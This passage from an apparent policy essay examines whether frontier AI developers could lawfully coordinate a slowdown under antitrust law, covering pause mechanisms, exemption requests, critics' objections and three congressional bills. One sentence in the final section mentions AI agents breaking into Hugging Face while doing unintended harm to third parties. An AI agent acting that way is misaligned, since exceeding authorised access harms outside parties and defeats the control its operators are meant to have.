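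Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how this could apply to AI. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and notify the others, which would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves:

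| How developers would pause | Legal risk | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Small, unless rivals respond |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which can order pauses | Moderate, because one firm's failed test still stops another's work | Larger |
| All sign a formal agreement to pause | High, because a court may call it a limit on output | Larger still, if they keep to it |
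| A law requires them to pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Depends on the law and its enforcement |

Commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to last. A prosecutor would also use them as evidence of an illegal agreement between competitors.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the market. The engineers' ban also covered every project, whereas a pause triggered by a failed test would cover only particular models. But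 a company's lawyers could not promise that a court would accept this distinction.

Private lawsuits add to the risk because a successful plaintiff can recover three times the loss. Suppose a pause left 10 million subscribers with a service worth $5 a month less to each of them, for six months, than competition would have given them. They would lose $300 million in total, and the developers could owe $900 million.

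Nine days after Amodei's September essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs would need more evidence than four chief executives praising the same plan in public, which they can do without making an agreement. But the suit shows that developers have reason to be careful about what they say to each other.

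The legally safest option is for each developer to decide for itself, and this may still help rivals slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can hold back without government help if each sees what the other is doing and responds. Evaluators could make that possible without a contract between the firms by publishing developers' progress. A court might still infer an agreement if the developers used those reports to signal their plans to each other.

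### Do developers need an exemption?

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, worked earlier in 2026 to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted that companies could sincerely want more regulation while seeking an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

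The two requests can be consistent, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. A developer that expects Congress to take years might sincerely want a law and also want permission for an agreement in the meantime. Making both requests is more suspicious if the agreement would continue after the law took effect or cover matters the law did not address.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and argue that companies can hold properly structured safety talks without one. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and his *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

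Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a similar view. They opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would object to a plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. Another pointed out that guidance is easier to withdraw than a law if the technology changes.

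Whether developers need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to do together. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses testing safety jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, none of which requires anyone to build less. Guidance is probably enough for most of these. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, also suggests copying the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cybersecurity threats.

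Guidance offers much less protection to an agreement to limit speed. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would not stop state attorneys general or subscribers from suing. The claim that no exemption is needed is therefore convincing for safety tests but weak for a binding slowdown. A law that itself limited the speed of development would remove the problem. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though he wrote in June that it was the least likely in the near term.

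### The case against pacing

The critics have a strong economic argument even if the developers' fears are sincere. A slowdown would let developers earn money from each model for longer, and it could preserve the leader's position. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the follower needs 12 months to get to where the leader is today, so the rule doubles the lead in calendar time. Investors would have less reason to fund a newcomer that could not legally move faster than the firm it wanted to overtake.

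Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Karpf, who does want regulation, notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing and said the company had too much safety work to do, though it was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

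Sacks's challenge is a useful test of sincerity, but a sincere developer could fail it. Gan estimates that one developer's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, so a company may refuse to slow down alone and still want a rule that binds everyone. Developers have also partly met the challenge. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and delayed training its next model, and OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work for short periods.

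The objection about China is harder to answer. Amodei himself wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. Judging by how soon a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos, the American lead in exploiting security flaws is about eight months. If Chinese developers did not slow down, American developers would lose that lead after stopping completely for eight months or working at half speed for 16. Either way, they would have delayed their own progress by only eight months, less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

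He could reply that the lead isn't fixed. If Chinese developers do improve their models by training on American models' answers, slower progress in America would slow them too. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips and stop this copying, which would lengthen the lead. But these measures also protect American developers' profits, which makes the charge of protectionism more plausible. China might also agree to slow down if it feared the same catastrophe. By November, the two governments had taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would be a much smaller commitment than a verified limit on speed.

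Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so a rule that required safeguards to keep working after release would be much harder for open-weight developers to meet than for Anthropic. The rule would reduce competition, but it could be justified if the models were dangerous enough. Willison notes Anthropic's statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but a strict enough safety rule could amount to a ban on the most powerful ones.

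### Four tests for an agreement

A safety agreement should place the tightest limits on the firms closest to a dangerous level of capability. If the speed limit applied only above the leader's present level, the leader in the example would have to slow down at once, while the follower could reach that level in six months instead of 12. The leader would lose some of its advantage, so a cartel run by leaders would be unlikely to choose this rule. Firms below the dangerous level, including newcomers, should also be free to build and sell what they like, though this freedom helps newcomers less if the level is set so low that they reach it before they can compete.

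The agreement should not cover prices, wages or who serves which customers, because none of these affects whether a model is safe to build. Developers that need to slow their research can still compete to offer cheaper or more reliable versions of their existing models.

Finally, outsiders should set the danger level, check compliance and publish what they find. Developers alone should not choose these outsiders, or the evaluators might compete by being lenient, as New York's garages did. Outside verification also lets developers prove they have slowed down without revealing commercial secrets to rivals.

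| | Is it hardest on the leaders? | Does it spare newcomers? | Does it leave prices and customers alone? | Do outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Slightly, since mainly leading firms signed | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without legal penalties |
| Amodei's November plan | Only if followers can catch up while leaders wait | Probably, since it targets leading developers | Yes | Yes, from inside the companies |
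| Broad antitrust exemption | Only if Congress adds conditions | Only if Congress adds conditions | Only if Congress adds conditions | Only if Congress adds conditions |

The Accord does well mainly because it requires so little. Amodei's plan looks more like a safety measure than a cartel, but its wait of 60 to 90 days could make it either one, depending on who has to wait. A rule that made every developer wait after each new model, however weak, would protect the leader, while one that applied only to developers of models above the danger level would let the rest catch up. A broad exemption is the worst of the three because it would permit agreements without ensuring that they made anyone safer.

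### The bills before Congress

Transformer reported that by early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Because the government would impose the limits, developers could obey them without making an agreement with each other. None would override stronger state laws, so none would give developers the relief OpenAI asked for in 2025. Under all three, companies could still capture the regulator, because its decisions would be worth billions to them.

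Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. This puts little burden on newcomers, but a developer might not know in advance what would get its model blocked. That is a serious weakness after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June, because vague powers encourage companies to please officials instead of making their models safer.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An approval process with published standards could pass all four tests, but one without them would invite favouritism. Approval before release also comes late. Unless the regulator could act earlier, a developer could use an unapproved model internally to build the next one, which is the loop Amodei most wants to slow.

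The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, deals with the race most directly. It would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The limits on capability growth could protect the leaders, depending on whether the regulator applied them to everyone or only above a danger level. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the entire takeoff in Gan's example of a full-speed race.
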